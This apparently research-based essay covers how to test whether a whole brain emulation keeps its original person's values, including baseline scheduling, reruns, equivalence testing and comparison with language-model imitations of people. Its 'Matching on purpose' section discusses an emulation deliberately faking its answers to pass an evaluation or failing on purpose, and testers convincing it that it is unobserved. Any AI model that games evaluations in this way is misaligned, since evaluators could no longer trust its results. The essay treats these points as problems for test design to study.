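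In one baseline session, the original could do the value tasks while holding a seven-digit number in mind, to show in advance how a cognitive fault might affect her choices. If distraction makes her refuse more offers but doesn't change her donations, and her emulation shows the same pattern, weak concentration is a good explanation. It would not be a good explanation if the emulation refused the usual number of offers but donated half as much. Nobody has tried this with a whole battery.

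A trial in living people could show how well the complete battery works. The injury studies compare patients with other people, not with their own earlier answers. But two of Koenigs and colleagues' six patients had brain damage from surgery to remove tumours. People awaiting such surgery could take the battery several times beforehand and again after they recover, though a slow-growing tumour may already have changed them before the first test. People with Parkinson's disease could take it before their first dose of a dopamine agonist and again later. Some would start gambling after taking the drug, and the examiner could check whether their scores had changed more than those of patients who didn't.

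## Scheduling the sessions before the scan and after the emulation starts

A complete battery would probably take two to three hours. The closest model for a timetable is the 12-week study by Schurr and colleagues. Practice changed people's scores most at the start, but some scores were still changing well after the first few sessions. Schurr and colleagues expect wider spacing to weaken the effect of practice. Only 67 of the 90 participants completed the patience task every week, so booking some spare dates would be sensible.

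Nobody has published a timetable for a value baseline. Someone with a year to go before the scan could follow this one:

| Time before the scan | Sessions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 rehearsal, not counted | Gets the largest practice effects out of the way |
| 10 to 12 months | 4, with gaps of two days to four weeks | Shows how much she varies from day to day |
| 3 to 9 months | 3, one in each of the next three seasons | Shows slow drift and any seasonal variation |
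| Last month | 3, the last as close to the scan as her health allows | Brings the baseline up to date |

This schedule gives ten counted sessions and takes roughly 30 hours. The first and last groups fall in the same season, so a difference between them is more likely to be drift than a seasonal effect. Someone with only a month left could do a rehearsal and four shorter sessions a few days apart.

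At each session, the examiner should note the person's mood, anxiety, pain, sleep, last meal, any illness, and the dose and time of every medicine. It is better to ask about mood just before the tasks begin, because Schurr and colleagues list as a limitation that their surveys asked about the day as a whole. The examiner shouldn't postpone a session just because the person slept badly. If she took the battery only on good days, there would be no comparable results for an emulation that starts on a bad day.

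### Starting from the last days of a life

It is uncertain how much of the original's pain, fear or sedation at death would survive the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, point out that the scanning methods they discuss record the tissue's structure, not its activity. Anything the brain held only as ongoing firing would be lost, and the chemical signals diffusing between cells might be too. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the emulation to have amnesia for the time just before the scan.

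A final panic or a single dose of sedative might leave no trace in the synapses, while months of pain or strong medication could have changed them. People have recovered after comas, and after cold-water accidents that temporarily stopped their brain activity, so an interruption doesn't necessarily change what a person wants. But those people woke up with their own body chemistry, whereas the builders of an emulation have to choose its starting levels of hormones and other signalling chemicals. Typical levels might make the emulation calmer than the dying person was.

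The examiner should record which levels the builders chose, and should keep sessions from the person's final illness separate instead of averaging them with the rest. If the emulation's answers at first resemble those the person gave when ill, and later resemble those she gave when well, it is probably recovering much as a patient would.

A 20-minute session on her last lucid day would be worthwhile because it would be the best record of the state the emulation starts from, even though it would be a poor guide to her usual values. The emulation may also have no memory of the session, in which case it could not simply repeat her answers.

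### Restarting from a saved state

An examiner can repeat a session with an emulation without it remembering the earlier run, which is impossible with a living person. The computer saves the emulation's complete state before the session, and the examiner reloads that state before each repeat. Practice and boredom therefore do not build up, however often the examiner repeats the session.

Each rerun of the emulation needs fresh random noise. Real neurons are noisy, and models usually imitate this with random numbers that a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons, not copied from any one person's wiring, that uses a seed to rebuild the same connections whenever it needs them. If an emulation's noise also came from an unchanged seed, and the examiner asked the same questions at the same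 moments, the emulation should give the same answers every time, so the examiner would learn nothing from the repeats. The noise should therefore have its own seed, which the examiner can change without altering the wiring.

Reruns average out choice noise, but every run starts from the same morning, with the same mood and the same night's sleep behind it. Suppose the emulation's gifts to a charity vary with an SD of $3 from day to day, and choice noise adds an SD of $4 within a day. The typical error in its average gift is then:

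| Plan | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 run | $5.00 |
| 100 reruns of one morning | $3.03 |
| 1 run on each of 4 days | $2.50 |
| 5 reruns on each of 4 days | $1.75 |
| 25 reruns on each of 4 days | $1.55 |

Testing the emulation on four ordinary days is better than rerunning one morning 100 times. Reruns also don't make the baseline more precise. If the original's gifts varied in the same way, the average of her ten sessions before the scan would have a typical error of $1.58, however many times the examiner restarted the emulation.

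Variation between the emulation's reruns is harder to compare with variation between the original person's sessions. She remembered her earlier sessions, and may have given $20 each time partly because she had given $20 before. Her emulation might vary more between reruns simply because it cannot remember the previous one.

Reruns can also test the software. Linssen and Koene note that it is easy to run versions of a model with different technical settings, such as the time step, which is the interval at which the computer updates every neuron. If the time step is too long, neurons can fire in an artificial rhythm. If the examiner halves the time step and reruns the same morning, and the emulation becomes more patient, then the simulation method at least partly caused its earlier impatience.

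### Whether restarting wrongs the emulation

If the emulation is conscious, loading a saved state ends someone's current experience or erases their memory of it. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation based on scans of thousands of volunteers. A company tests her, erases her memory when it dislikes her choices, adjusts her and tests her again. They argue that deleting her copies plausibly destroys persons, and that giving Emma pleasure later would not cancel the wrong.

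Other views make a short rerun look less serious. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Eric Schwitzgebel describes an artificial person who dies in a parachuting accident and returns from a backup five months old. He suggests death would become a matter of degree, since losing five months resembles amnesia, while returning to a backup made at age five would be much more like dying. On that view, two hours is a small loss. Shulman mentions people who would consider being deleted and replaced by last night's copy no worse than forgetting a night out.

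But a run that spends two hours in distress has suffered for two hours even if the experience is forgotten, and 50 reruns would mean 100 hours of distress. It would be prudent to rerun only dull tasks, such as choices between sums of money, and never the upsetting dilemmas. The table gives another reason to limit reruns, since going from five a day to 25 reduces the error by only 20 cents.

The original's consent before the scan helps, but she isn't the one who will go through the reruns. The examiner could also ask the emulation, save its state just after it agrees, and start every run from that state, so that it remembers having just agreed. The emulation might still change its mind during a run and ask for that run not to end. The examiner needs to decide beforehand how to respond, and letting the run continue seems safest.

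### Passing from memory

Restarting an emulation from its saved state removes its memory of its own tests, but that state still contains the original person's memories of the baseline tests. The emulation could therefore still pass by repeating the answers it remembers.

The usual remedy is parallel forms, which are versions of a test with different questions of the same kind and difficulty. One form might offer $40 now or $55 in 62 days, and another $44 now or $61 in 64 days. But answers to different questions are harder to compare than answers to identical ones. Mixing old and new questions keeps some identical questions for comparison and also provides a check on memory.

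Suppose a model fitted to the original's preferences correctly predicted 85 per cent of her answers to repeated questions and 75 per cent of her answers to new ones. For the emulation, it also predicts 85 per cent of the answers to repeated questions, but only 60 per cent of the answers to new ones. With 100 new questions, a drop that large would rarely happen by chance. The most likely explanation is that the emulation remembers the old answers but no longer shares the preferences behind them.

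An emulation that remembers what sort of person the original was can still work out her answers to a parallel form. For example, it may infer that she would have given $20 to a charity it has never seen before.

### Matching on purpose

The emulation may have strong reasons to try to pass the test if its property, its family's acceptance or its continued running depends on the result. Bradley and Saad compare an emulation under test to a prisoner, who can behave well to win release without sharing the prison's aims. A faithful emulation would have the same incentive as a faulty one, so signs that it was trying to pass would not prove it was faulty. An emulation could also fail on purpose, for example to get out of a promise the original made.

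Several precautions would make deliberate matching harder:

- **Sealed scoring rules.** Before the scan, the examiner writes down which answers will count and how, and leaves the document with a third party. The original must not see it, because her emulation would remember it.
- **Filler items.** Questions that do not count, mixed in with the rest, make it harder to guess what the examiner is looking for.
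- **No reward for matching.** The original sets aside money before the scan to keep the emulation running whatever the result, and a contract says so.
- **Consistency checks.** Linssen and Koene note that tests can include measures of exaggeration and inconsistent answering.

None of these measures is secure. The emulation may not believe the contract, and the examiner can't promise that a husband will accept the emulation as his wife. Filler items do little to disguise a question about giving money away. An emulation that knows its original well could also imitate her quite consistently.

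As with the questionnaires, the examiner could ask the emulation to choose as the original would have. If it can do this almost perfectly on new questions, matching answers in the ordinary sessions are weaker evidence that it shares the original's values.

A more powerful method is to convince the emulation that the tests are over and then watch what it does. Bradley and Saad list this kind of deception among the wrongs done to Emma. It would also be hard to repeat, since an emulation that discovered the trick might never again believe it was unobserved. Observing the emulation over a long period, with its knowledge and consent, is slower but more defensible, and keeping up an act for months is harder than doing so for two hours.

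### Running faster or slower than life

An emulation may run faster or slower than real time. At ten times normal speed, it lives through 300 days while 30 pass outside. Suppose the original person had a discount rate of 0.010 a day. She valued $100 in 30 days at about $77, so she preferred it to $50 now. If the emulation is just as patient but counts the delay as 300 days, it values the same $100 at only $25 and takes the $50.

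Every question about delay must therefore specify experienced time or calendar time. Experienced time is the natural choice when the emulation will spend the money itself, so "30 days" should mean 30 days as the emulation experiences them, which is three calendar days at ten times normal speed. Calendar time is better for a donation to famine relief because that is the time the people waiting for food experience. The simplest solution is to run the emulation at normal speed throughout the testing period.

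That may not be possible at first, since Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run slowly if computing power is scarce. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a human-scale simulation, again not a copy of a particular person, that ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. At 100 times slower, a two-hour session would take more than eight days, and the emulation would live through less than four days in a calendar year. It could not talk to its brother on the phone or play a game against a live partner. The examiner would have to use recorded partners and could test the emulation on very few separate days.

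### The simulated body and its surroundings

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate simulated body, which supplies enough signals for the emulation to function and act, from a convincing one, which feels almost or exactly like the original. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the dispute over which is needed. Some argue that hormones and other body chemistry constantly affect the brain, so reproducing a person's temperament and drives may require simulating her own body chemistry. Others reply that people remain themselves after losing limbs or having organs replaced.

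For tests of values, simulated body chemistry probably matters more than simulated appearance. Even a simple model of nutrients and hormones might make the emulation hungry before lunch, so the examiner should log its simulated meals and sleep as carefully as the original person's real ones.

The emulation may be unable to control its body at first. The original's spinal cord holds some of what she has learned about controlling her body, and a scan of the brain alone would miss it. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation might adapt to a generic spinal cord, but that this could take months of its own time. Its body would be essentially paralysed until then, so tasks that need typing, such as copying strings of letters for donations, would have to wait. Eye movements do not depend on the spinal cord, so in some baseline sessions the original should answer by looking at the option she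 chooses.

She could also take some sessions through a headset, in the virtual room where her emulation will take its tests. If her answers there differ from her answers in an ordinary room, the examiner will know how much of any later difference between her and the emulation to attribute to the virtual room. The virtual room does not have to be perfect, because people overlook errors of up to 20 per cent in an object's length when they are not paying attention to it, though only about 3 per cent when they are.

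### The first hours, weeks and months

Linssen and Koene suggest testing directly after the upload "under appropriately defined conditions", but they do not define those conditions. In its first hours, the emulation may be unable to move, may have lost its memory of the previous day, and may have just learned that its original is dead. Its answers during that time could reflect shock more than its values.

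An emulation can't wait in an empty room until it feels better, because, as Sandberg and Bostrom note, sensory deprivation appears to cause intellectual and perceptual problems within days. It needs company and things to do, but those experiences might change it.

Among living people, patience and stated values are fairly steady over a few weeks, whereas one would hope that the worst confusion passes in days. The first week or two therefore seems a better time for the main comparison than the first hour. The upload could change values faster than ordinary life does, so a short early test is still worthwhile. The times in this schedule are the emulation's own:

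| Time after the start | What to do |
|---|---|
| First hours | Explain what has happened; check sight, hearing and understanding; no value tests |
| End of the first day, if those checks go well | A 20-minute set of choices, answered by eye movement |
| Days 3 to 14 | Three full sessions on separate days, for the main comparison |
| Weeks 3 to 8 | Four more, spaced like the original's first four |
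| Months 3, 6, 9 and 12 | One each, to follow later change |

If the emulation is still confused or distressed on day 3, the examiner should postpone the main comparison. The later sessions assume that the emulation can learn. The synapses in Feng and colleagues' simulation never change, and an emulation built that way would probably not form lasting memories, so in month 3 it might not remember the examiner.

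## Telling copying damage from reasonable changes of preference

The examiner may be sure that the emulation chooses differently from its original and still not know why. The copying may have been faulty, but the emulation also wakes up in a body that doesn't age, perhaps with no bills to pay, and learns that its original is dead. Any of these circumstances could change the choices of a perfectly copied person.

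In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a perfect upload, in which a computational element duplicates the input and output of every neuron. Given the same inputs, it would do what the original brain would have done. A difference from the baseline is therefore copying damage only if the original person, in the emulation's situation, would have chosen differently from the emulation. If she would have grown bitter there, a faithful emulation will too. The examiner can't put her in that situation, and so has to work out what she would have done.

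### The same tastes in new circumstances

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argued that economists should explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices or incomes, including hidden ones, rather than by changes in taste. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. Someone who hears a lot of good music, for example, seems to acquire a taste for it. On their account, listening builds skill, so each hour yields more enjoyment and the hidden price of enjoyment falls. They added that people have less reason to build such skills when they have few years left to use them. An emulation that doesn't age might therefore take up the cello at once, although its 70-year-old original thought it was too late.

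Generosity can change in the same way. Suppose the famine-relief donor has $2,000 a month, spends $1,600 on living expenses, and gives away $200, half of what is left. Her emulation has the same income, but its only expense is $600 for its computer, so by the same rule it should give $700. If it still gave $200, it would match the baseline but be giving away only a seventh of its spare money instead of half.

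This assumes the examiner knows her rule. If she had decided to give a tenth of her income regardless of her bills, $200 would be the faithful answer. One month's record fits both rules, so the baseline should include her gifts from months when she was short of money and months when she wasn't.

Having backups could change how an emulation answers moral dilemmas. An emulation that can be restored from last night's copy may regard its own death as a minor loss, and may judge a dilemma differently if the victims have backups too. In the footbridge dilemma, where pushing a man to his death would save five others, the man has no backup. If the emulation has become more willing to push him, its own backups don't explain the change well, unless it now takes death more lightly in general, which would be a change in its underlying preferences. The examiner could present each dilemma in two versions,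 with and without backups for the victims.

Not ageing should make an emulation only slightly more patient over short delays. A healthy woman of 50 has well under a 0.1 per cent chance of dying in the next 60 days, so removing that risk adds only a few cents to what $100 in 60 days is worth to her. If she had a 50 per cent chance of dying within the year, removing the risk would raise that value from about $56 to $62.50. This would look like a fall in her discount rate from 0.013 to 0.010 a day, which the battery would probably not detect. The effect grows with the delay, so an ageless emulation's extra patience should be clearest in choices involving delays of years.

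In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Oesterheld collects many predictions of this kind, mostly from the economist Robin Hanson. Emulations don't need to farm animals for food, so they may care more about animals. They can visit virtual parks, so they may care less about real nature. In a competitive economy they may work long hours for low pay and have little to give away, although the donor's lower bills suggest the opposite. Oesterheld, who also wants to apply these arguments to other civilisations, thinks they should shift probabilities by single percentage points at most.

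Several of the predictions assume that employers would choose to copy people who are already patient, or who don't mind that some of their copies will be short-lived. That selection could make a society of emulations patient, but it can't explain why one woman's emulation is more patient than she was.

### Where the distinction breaks down

If we applied the distinction between tastes and circumstances as strictly as Stigler and Becker intended, we couldn't classify any copying fault as a motivational error. They describe a heroin user as someone whose taste for euphoria stays the same but who needs more and more heroin to produce it. A copying fault fits the same description. If the fault left the emulation unmoved by other people's hunger, an economist could say that donations now produce less satisfaction but the taste for satisfaction is unchanged. Any result could be explained this way,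 so none could count as a change of taste. Stigler and Becker also reject impatience as a taste, writing that they know of no significant behaviour that it helps to explain.

The edge of the brain model is a more useful place to draw the line. The emulation's bank balance, prospects and body count as circumstances, while how its brain responds to them counts as part of the copy. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives the example of someone who prefers a rollercoaster to a vintage steam train at 20 and the train at 90. The person may have wanted physical pleasure all along, but the rollercoaster now causes nausea and a tight chest. Similarly, an emulation with a crude simulated tongue might stop ordering curry without any fault in its brain. Hormones are harder to classify, because the body makes them but they affect how the brain values things. The examiner should decide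 before testing whether the simulated hormones count as part of the copy.

*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* compares three models: one in which only a person's information changes, one in which their prior beliefs can change too, and one in which their fundamental desires can also change. The donor's emulation might stop giving because it has read that the charity wastes money, because it has become suspicious of charities in general, or because it no longer cares about people going hungry. Only the last is a change in what it fundamentally wants. Asking what it believes about the charity would help to distinguish these explanations, though a copying fault could also make it suspicious.

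### When experience changes the taste itself

Even a change in fundamental desires is not necessarily damage. Pettigrew describes people who drift from the political left to the right as they age, people whose values change abruptly after they are diagnosed with a serious illness, and police recruits who become more conformist because their colleagues are.

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it and also changes her core preferences. Her best-known example is having a first child. Paul argues that someone deciding whether to become a parent can't work out in the usual way how much she would value it, because she can't know what it will be like for her. Critics reply that she can ask people who have children. Waking up as an emulation would presumably be transformative in both respects, and the first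 person to be uploaded will have nobody to ask. Later ones could ask earlier emulations, but would be misled if those emulations were damaged.

Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that a person facing such a decision should treat herself as a collective of selves with different values. In the version he favours, she averages how much her past, present and future selves value each outcome, giving some selves more weight than others. Suppose the donor values a large gift at 8 and expects her emulation to value it at 3. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 6. This method could help her decide whether to be uploaded, or how to divide her money beforehand. It can't help the examiner tell damage from a reasonable change, because the average would include a damaged self unless the examiner already knew to exclude it.

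*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) examines Derek Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman who tries to control his later self. The nobleman, a young socialist, will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he does ask, and she refuses. Parfit approves, because he thinks personal identity consists of psychological connections, which can weaken over time. On this view, the man who is asking is not the self to whom she made the promise, so he can't release her from it.

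An original could leave similar instructions, such as "if my emulation stops caring about famine relief, treat it as a failed copy". Beck's objections to Parfit would apply to these instructions too. Parfit holds that nobody can bind someone else by a promise, so the young man had no right to give away a later self's inheritance. The wife may also have become a new self, in which case her promise no longer binds her. And the husband has kept many of the young man's memories and traits, so he may have kept some right to release her. An emulation could similarly argue that if it is the same person as the original, it can withdraw her instructions, and if it is someone else, she had no right to give them.

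The original might reply that she isn't binding anybody, only telling the examiner which values she considers essential. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show what caused a change. The nobleman lost his ideals through ordinary living. A perfect emulation of him as a young man might also ask for the land back 20 years later, and the examiner would be wrong to call this damage.

### How far upheavals move people's values

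Bardi, Lee and colleagues, in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, measured the values of four groups twice. They followed 811 adolescents in and around Germany for nine months, 129 British students from the start of their first year at university to the start of their second, another 119 students for three months, and 135 Australian adults for two years. Average shifts were small. After a year at university, students cared more about power and less about benevolence, each by about a fifth of the standard deviation of individual changes.

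The Australians also reported upheavals in their lives, on a scale that gives 100 points for the death of a spouse and 20 for a change of school. People with higher totals tended to change their values more, but the correlation was only 0.25, so life events accounted for about 6 per cent of the differences in how much people changed. The retest correlations for single values ranged from 0.26 to 0.58 in the whole group, and from 0.36 to 0.68 in the half with fewer upheavals. The scale adds all events together, so these figures can't be used to work out how much bereavement, disability or a new career alone would change someone's values. Pettigrew cites evidence that migrants come to share the values of their new country, at least to some extent.

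Some changes are temporary. Bardi and colleagues cite a study in which people valued security more after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later returned to their earlier level. An emulation might react the same way in its first weeks.

### Whether scattered shifts point to damage

Bardi and colleagues also examined which changes in people's scores for each value went together, and found that the changes formed nearly the same circle as the values themselves. Someone who came to care more about conformity tended to care more about security as well, and less about self-direction. They suggest this happens because holding two opposed values more strongly is uncomfortable. For example, an employee who has come to care more about both obedience and independence feels torn whenever her boss asks for something objectionable, and over time one of the values weakens.

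Nothing obvious would make a copying fault follow this pattern. It might strengthen both obedience and independence, or weaken only one of two values that normally change together. Shifts that break the pattern would therefore suggest damage, while shifts that follow it would suggest a genuine change of outlook. This inference is weak, and nobody has tested it.

The pattern in living people is weak. Its two main dimensions accounted for 33 to 36 per cent of the variation in people's changes, but two dimensions found this way would account for at least about a fifth even if there were no pattern. There were also exceptions. For example, among the students retested after three months, those who came to value pleasure more tended to value excitement less, although the two are neighbours on the circle.

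One person's changes can also look orderly by chance. If only random noise moves the four broad groups of values and the examiner centres the scores, openness to change will move in the opposite direction from conservation, and self-enhancement from self-transcendence, about 43 per cent of the time. Even if genuine change always produced this pattern, seeing it in one emulation would favour genuine change over noise by only about 2.3 to 1.

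Damage might be orderly as well. A fault that weakened the brain's response to rewards could make the emulation value both pleasure and excitement less, just as a genuine change might. Genuine change may also be scattered at first. Bardi and colleagues suggest that other values could take time to adjust to the first one that changes, though the students' changes were already fairly orderly after three months. The examiner should therefore treat a scattered pattern only as a reason to look more closely.

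### Five tests and what can mislead them

Timing is the most obvious clue. A copying fault is present when the emulation first runs, whereas experience usually takes time to change preferences. If the emulation matches the baseline for its first two weeks and then moves away from it over a year, experience is the more likely cause. But news such as the diagnosis of a serious illness can change people quickly, and the emulation gets momentous news on its first day. A fault can also take months to show, for instance if the model forms new memories incorrectly.

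The timing of a change is more informative when the emulation learns a single piece of news, because a circumstance like free computing can affect its choices only once it knows about that circumstance. If the emulation becomes more generous on the day it learns that somebody has paid its running costs for life, the news probably explains the change.

The examiner can also ask the emulation to choose as if it still had its old flat, its old bills and a body that would wear out. If only its circumstances have changed, its answers should return to the baseline. However, an emulation with damaged motives could reproduce its old answers from memory, so a return to the baseline is only weak evidence that its motives are intact. A failure to return is stronger evidence that something in the emulation has changed, provided it understood the instruction. A better test actually recreates some of the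 old circumstances, for example by giving the emulation a fixed allowance and charging it rent for a month.

The original person has to make the forecasts. Before the scan, she could repeat part of the battery, answering as if she had no rent, no hunger and no fixed lifespan. This would predict how the new circumstances alone should change her answers. She can probably forecast the effect of having no rent fairly well, because she knows what it is like to have more money or less. If Paul is right, she can't do the same for experiences that only an emulation can have.

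She could also list in advance the changes she would approve of, such as more patience, and those she would consider a loss, such as indifference to her brother. Her advance approval is at least a better test than asking the emulation afterwards whether it likes its new values. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains why by discussing nudges, which are small changes in how governments present choices. One proposed test of a nudge is whether people are glad of it afterwards. A man nudged into adopting a child will be glad because he has come to love the child, even if he had good reasons for not wanting one. A damaged emulation may be content with its values in the same way.

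Pettigrew considers asking people both before and after a change, and argues that this fails too. For an emulation, the main problem is that approving of a change doesn't show what caused it. A woman who always wished she were less anxious about money would approve of an emulation that was carefree about it, even if a copying fault had caused the change. The emulation will also remember her list of acceptable changes, so it will know which ones it can safely admit to.

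Living people who have been through upheavals provide another comparison. If the correlation of 0.25 held at the extremes, an upheaval three SDs above average would go with a total change in values only 0.75 SDs above average, so the examiner shouldn't excuse a far larger change as a normal reaction. But nobody in that sample had lost their body, and the results are little help in predicting the direction of change. For example, people with more life events changed more in how much they valued tradition, but some came to value it more and others less. People paralysed in accidents might be a closer comparison, but nobody knows in advance who will have an accident, so researchers would have to give the battery to a very large group and wait.

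Finally, two teams could build separate emulations from the same scan and keep them in the same circumstances. A change that appears in only one emulation probably comes from how that team built it. A change that appears in both could still be damage, because both teams worked from the same preserved tissue and may have left out the same chemical signals. If emulations are conscious, this test also creates a second person to check the first.

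### A sharp rise in patience

Suppose that a 66-year-old woman has an average discount rate of 0.010 a day over ten baseline sessions, so $100 in 60 days is worth $62.50 to her. Her emulation has a rate of 0.002 over three sessions in its first two weeks, so the same sum is worth about $89 to it. That is a shift of 1.4 SDs, based on the spread among the volunteers in the L-DOPA experiment. With ten sessions from the woman and three from the emulation, the examiner can detect a shift as small as about 0.74 SDs, so ordinary scatter is unlikely to explain the difference.

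The examiner first checks the computer's log and finds that the emulation ran at normal speed, so a mix-up between experienced time and calendar time can't explain the difference.

Next comes ageing. To explain the whole shift, the original would have to have believed that she had a 30 per cent chance of dying within 60 days. But her rate was the same a year before the scan, when she was healthy, and the questions told her to assume that she would be alive to collect the money. The other tests give these results:

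| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The rate was already 0.002 at the end of the first day and has stayed there | A fault, or an immediate reaction to the news |
| Choosing as if in its old life | 0.003 | More than its circumstances has changed |
| Paying rent for a month | 0.002 | Freedom from bills is not the reason |
| The original's forecast | 0.008 | She expected only a slight rise in patience |
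| Her advance approval | She would have welcomed more patience | Nothing about the cause |
| People after upheavals | Among the Boston tax-help clients, changes in income, work or family did not predict changes in patience | Such a large reaction would be unusual |
| A second emulation from the same scan | 0.009 | A fault in how the first team built its emulation |

The strongest evidence comes from the second emulation, which also woke up ageless with no rent to pay and received the same news, but did not become more patient. New circumstances alone therefore can't explain the first emulation's rate. Chance might explain it if the first emulation happened to spend its first morning thinking about its long future and the second did not. The examiner could check this by restarting the first emulation several times from its original saved state with fresh random noise. If its rate is close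 to 0.002 every time, the first team should look for a motivational error, perhaps in how it set the strength of a chemical signal.

If the second emulation's rate had also been 0.002, the cause would remain uncertain. Both teams might have made the same mistake, or becoming an emulation might make this woman more patient. Her forecast of 0.008 would be only weak evidence against a real change in her patience, because she had no way of knowing what being an emulation would be like.

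## Setting a pass mark and combining the results

Suppose the original scores 30 degrees on the social value orientation slider in her only session before the scan, and her emulation scores 18 in its only session afterwards. The gap of 12 degrees is smaller than the 17 needed to detect a change with one session each, so the examiner can't conclude that anything changed. The examiner can't conclude that nothing changed either, because these scores are about 2.6 times as likely if the true drop is 12 degrees as if there is no drop.

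Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call mistaking "no significant difference" for "no difference" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them supported the claim only with a non-significant result. An examiner who made this mistake would be more likely to pass a faulty emulation after fewer test sessions, because fewer sessions find fewer faults.

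### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two things are the same. The examiner first sets the smallest difference that would matter, such as 10 degrees in either direction. One test then checks whether the results rule out a true rise of 10 degrees or more, and another does the same for a drop. Each test has a 5 per cent error rate. The emulation has to pass both, which means the 90 per cent confidence interval around the observed gap, extending 1.645 standard errors each way, must lie entirely between −10 and 10.

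The slider's standard error of measurement is 6.1 degrees, so the difference between one session from the person and one from the emulation has a standard error of 8.6 degrees. The interval then extends 14.2 degrees each way, which is too wide to fit inside the limits even if the two scores are identical. With six sessions from each, the standard error falls to 3.5 degrees and the interval extends 5.8 degrees each way, so the emulation passes if the observed gap is under about 4.2 degrees.

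| Sessions on each side | Error of the gap | Largest gap that shows equivalence | Chance that a perfect emulation passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6° | None | 0% |
| 3 | 5.0° | 1.8° | 28% |
| 6 | 3.5° | 4.2° | 77% |
| 10 | 2.7° | 5.5° | 96% |

With six sessions on each side, a gap of more than 6.9 degrees is too large to be explained by ordinary scatter. If the gap is between 4.2 and 6.9 degrees, the examiner can show neither a change nor equivalence, so the result is undecided. Lakens points out that a difference can also be real but negligible. With ten sessions on each side, for example, a gap of 5.4 degrees would be a detectable change and still pass.

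A sensible rule is to fail a measure when the gap is detectable and the results don't show equivalence. A failure doesn't prove that the change exceeds the limit, because with six sessions an observed gap of 8 degrees is compatible with a true change of only 3.

### Choosing the limit

Tomek and colleagues write that no universal rule exists for choosing the limit, which depends on the context and on the consequences of the result. By convention, drug regulators count a new version of a drug as equivalent to the existing one only if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two falls within 0.80 to 1.25. Nobody has agreed on a similar limit for a person's values.

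The 10-degree limit is a judgment, but there are reasons for choosing it. It is a little over a third of the distance between typical prosocial and selfish scores. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues found that 79 per cent of month-to-month changes were smaller than 6.8 degrees and 93 per cent were smaller than 13.6, so a lasting shift of 10 degrees would be larger than most people's ordinary variation. The original is probably the best person to set the limit, because she knows how much less generous she could become before she minded.

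Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical grounds for a limit should use the smallest effect they have enough data to examine. That is a reasonable way for psychologists to start, but it would be a bad rule here. With one session on each side, the limit would have to be about 25 degrees to give a perfect emulation an 80 per cent chance of passing, and that is nearly the whole distance from typical generosity to typical selfishness.

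### What an imitation can achieve without a brain

The upper benchmark, the best match an examiner can expect, is the original's agreement with herself from one session to another. The lower benchmark should be the match achieved by an imitation, an AI system that predicts a person's answers from interviews or records without any copy of the brain. If the imitation matches the original as well as the emulation does, the emulation's match is poor evidence that the copying worked.

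The comparison is fair because an emulation that had lost the original's motives could also work out her answers from its memories of her. It would have far more information than any interview provides, so it would probably score at least as well as an imitation.

Rothblatt's Terasem experiment, with its stored records, was a forerunner of today's imitations of people. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported the first large test of such imitations. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and, in the role of the person interviewed, answered surveys and a personality questionnaire and played five economic games. The participants did the same tasks themselves and repeated them two weeks later.

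In 2026 Park and colleagues revised the study, using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and giving the model survey answers as well as the interviews. For each version of the study, the table shows the reported agreement between the imitation and the person, then between the person's original answers and their retest.

| Task | 2024 imitation | 2024 retest | 2026 imitation | 2026 retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
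| Surveys (same answer) | 69% | 81% | 73% | 80% |
| Personality (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Economic games (correlation) | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.90 |

Surveys and personality questionnaires are therefore easy to imitate, and getting easier. A model that Park and colleagues trained on the participants' own responses reached 75 per cent on the surveys. Game choices are harder to imitate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 2026 imitation's predictions differed from people's choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everybody. People's repeat choices differed from their own earlier ones by only 0.21. An emulation that matched its original on the games as closely as she matched herself would do something the imitations can't yet do.

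### Why high scores can mean little

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, built a public dataset from 2,058 Americans who each answered 500 questions. Their imitations of these people predicted answers to questions held back from the model with 71.7 per cent accuracy. Random guessing scored 59.2 per cent, and people who were retested matched their own earlier answers 81.7 per cent of the time, so the imitations covered just over half of the distance from guessing to self-agreement. Dividing the imitations' accuracy by the retest figure gives 88 per cent, which is less impressive than it looks because random guessing would get 72 per cent by the same calculation.

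The same participants later took part in 19 new studies. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared the participants' new answers with those of imitations built from all 500 earlier answers, and with those of simpler imitations.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
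| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

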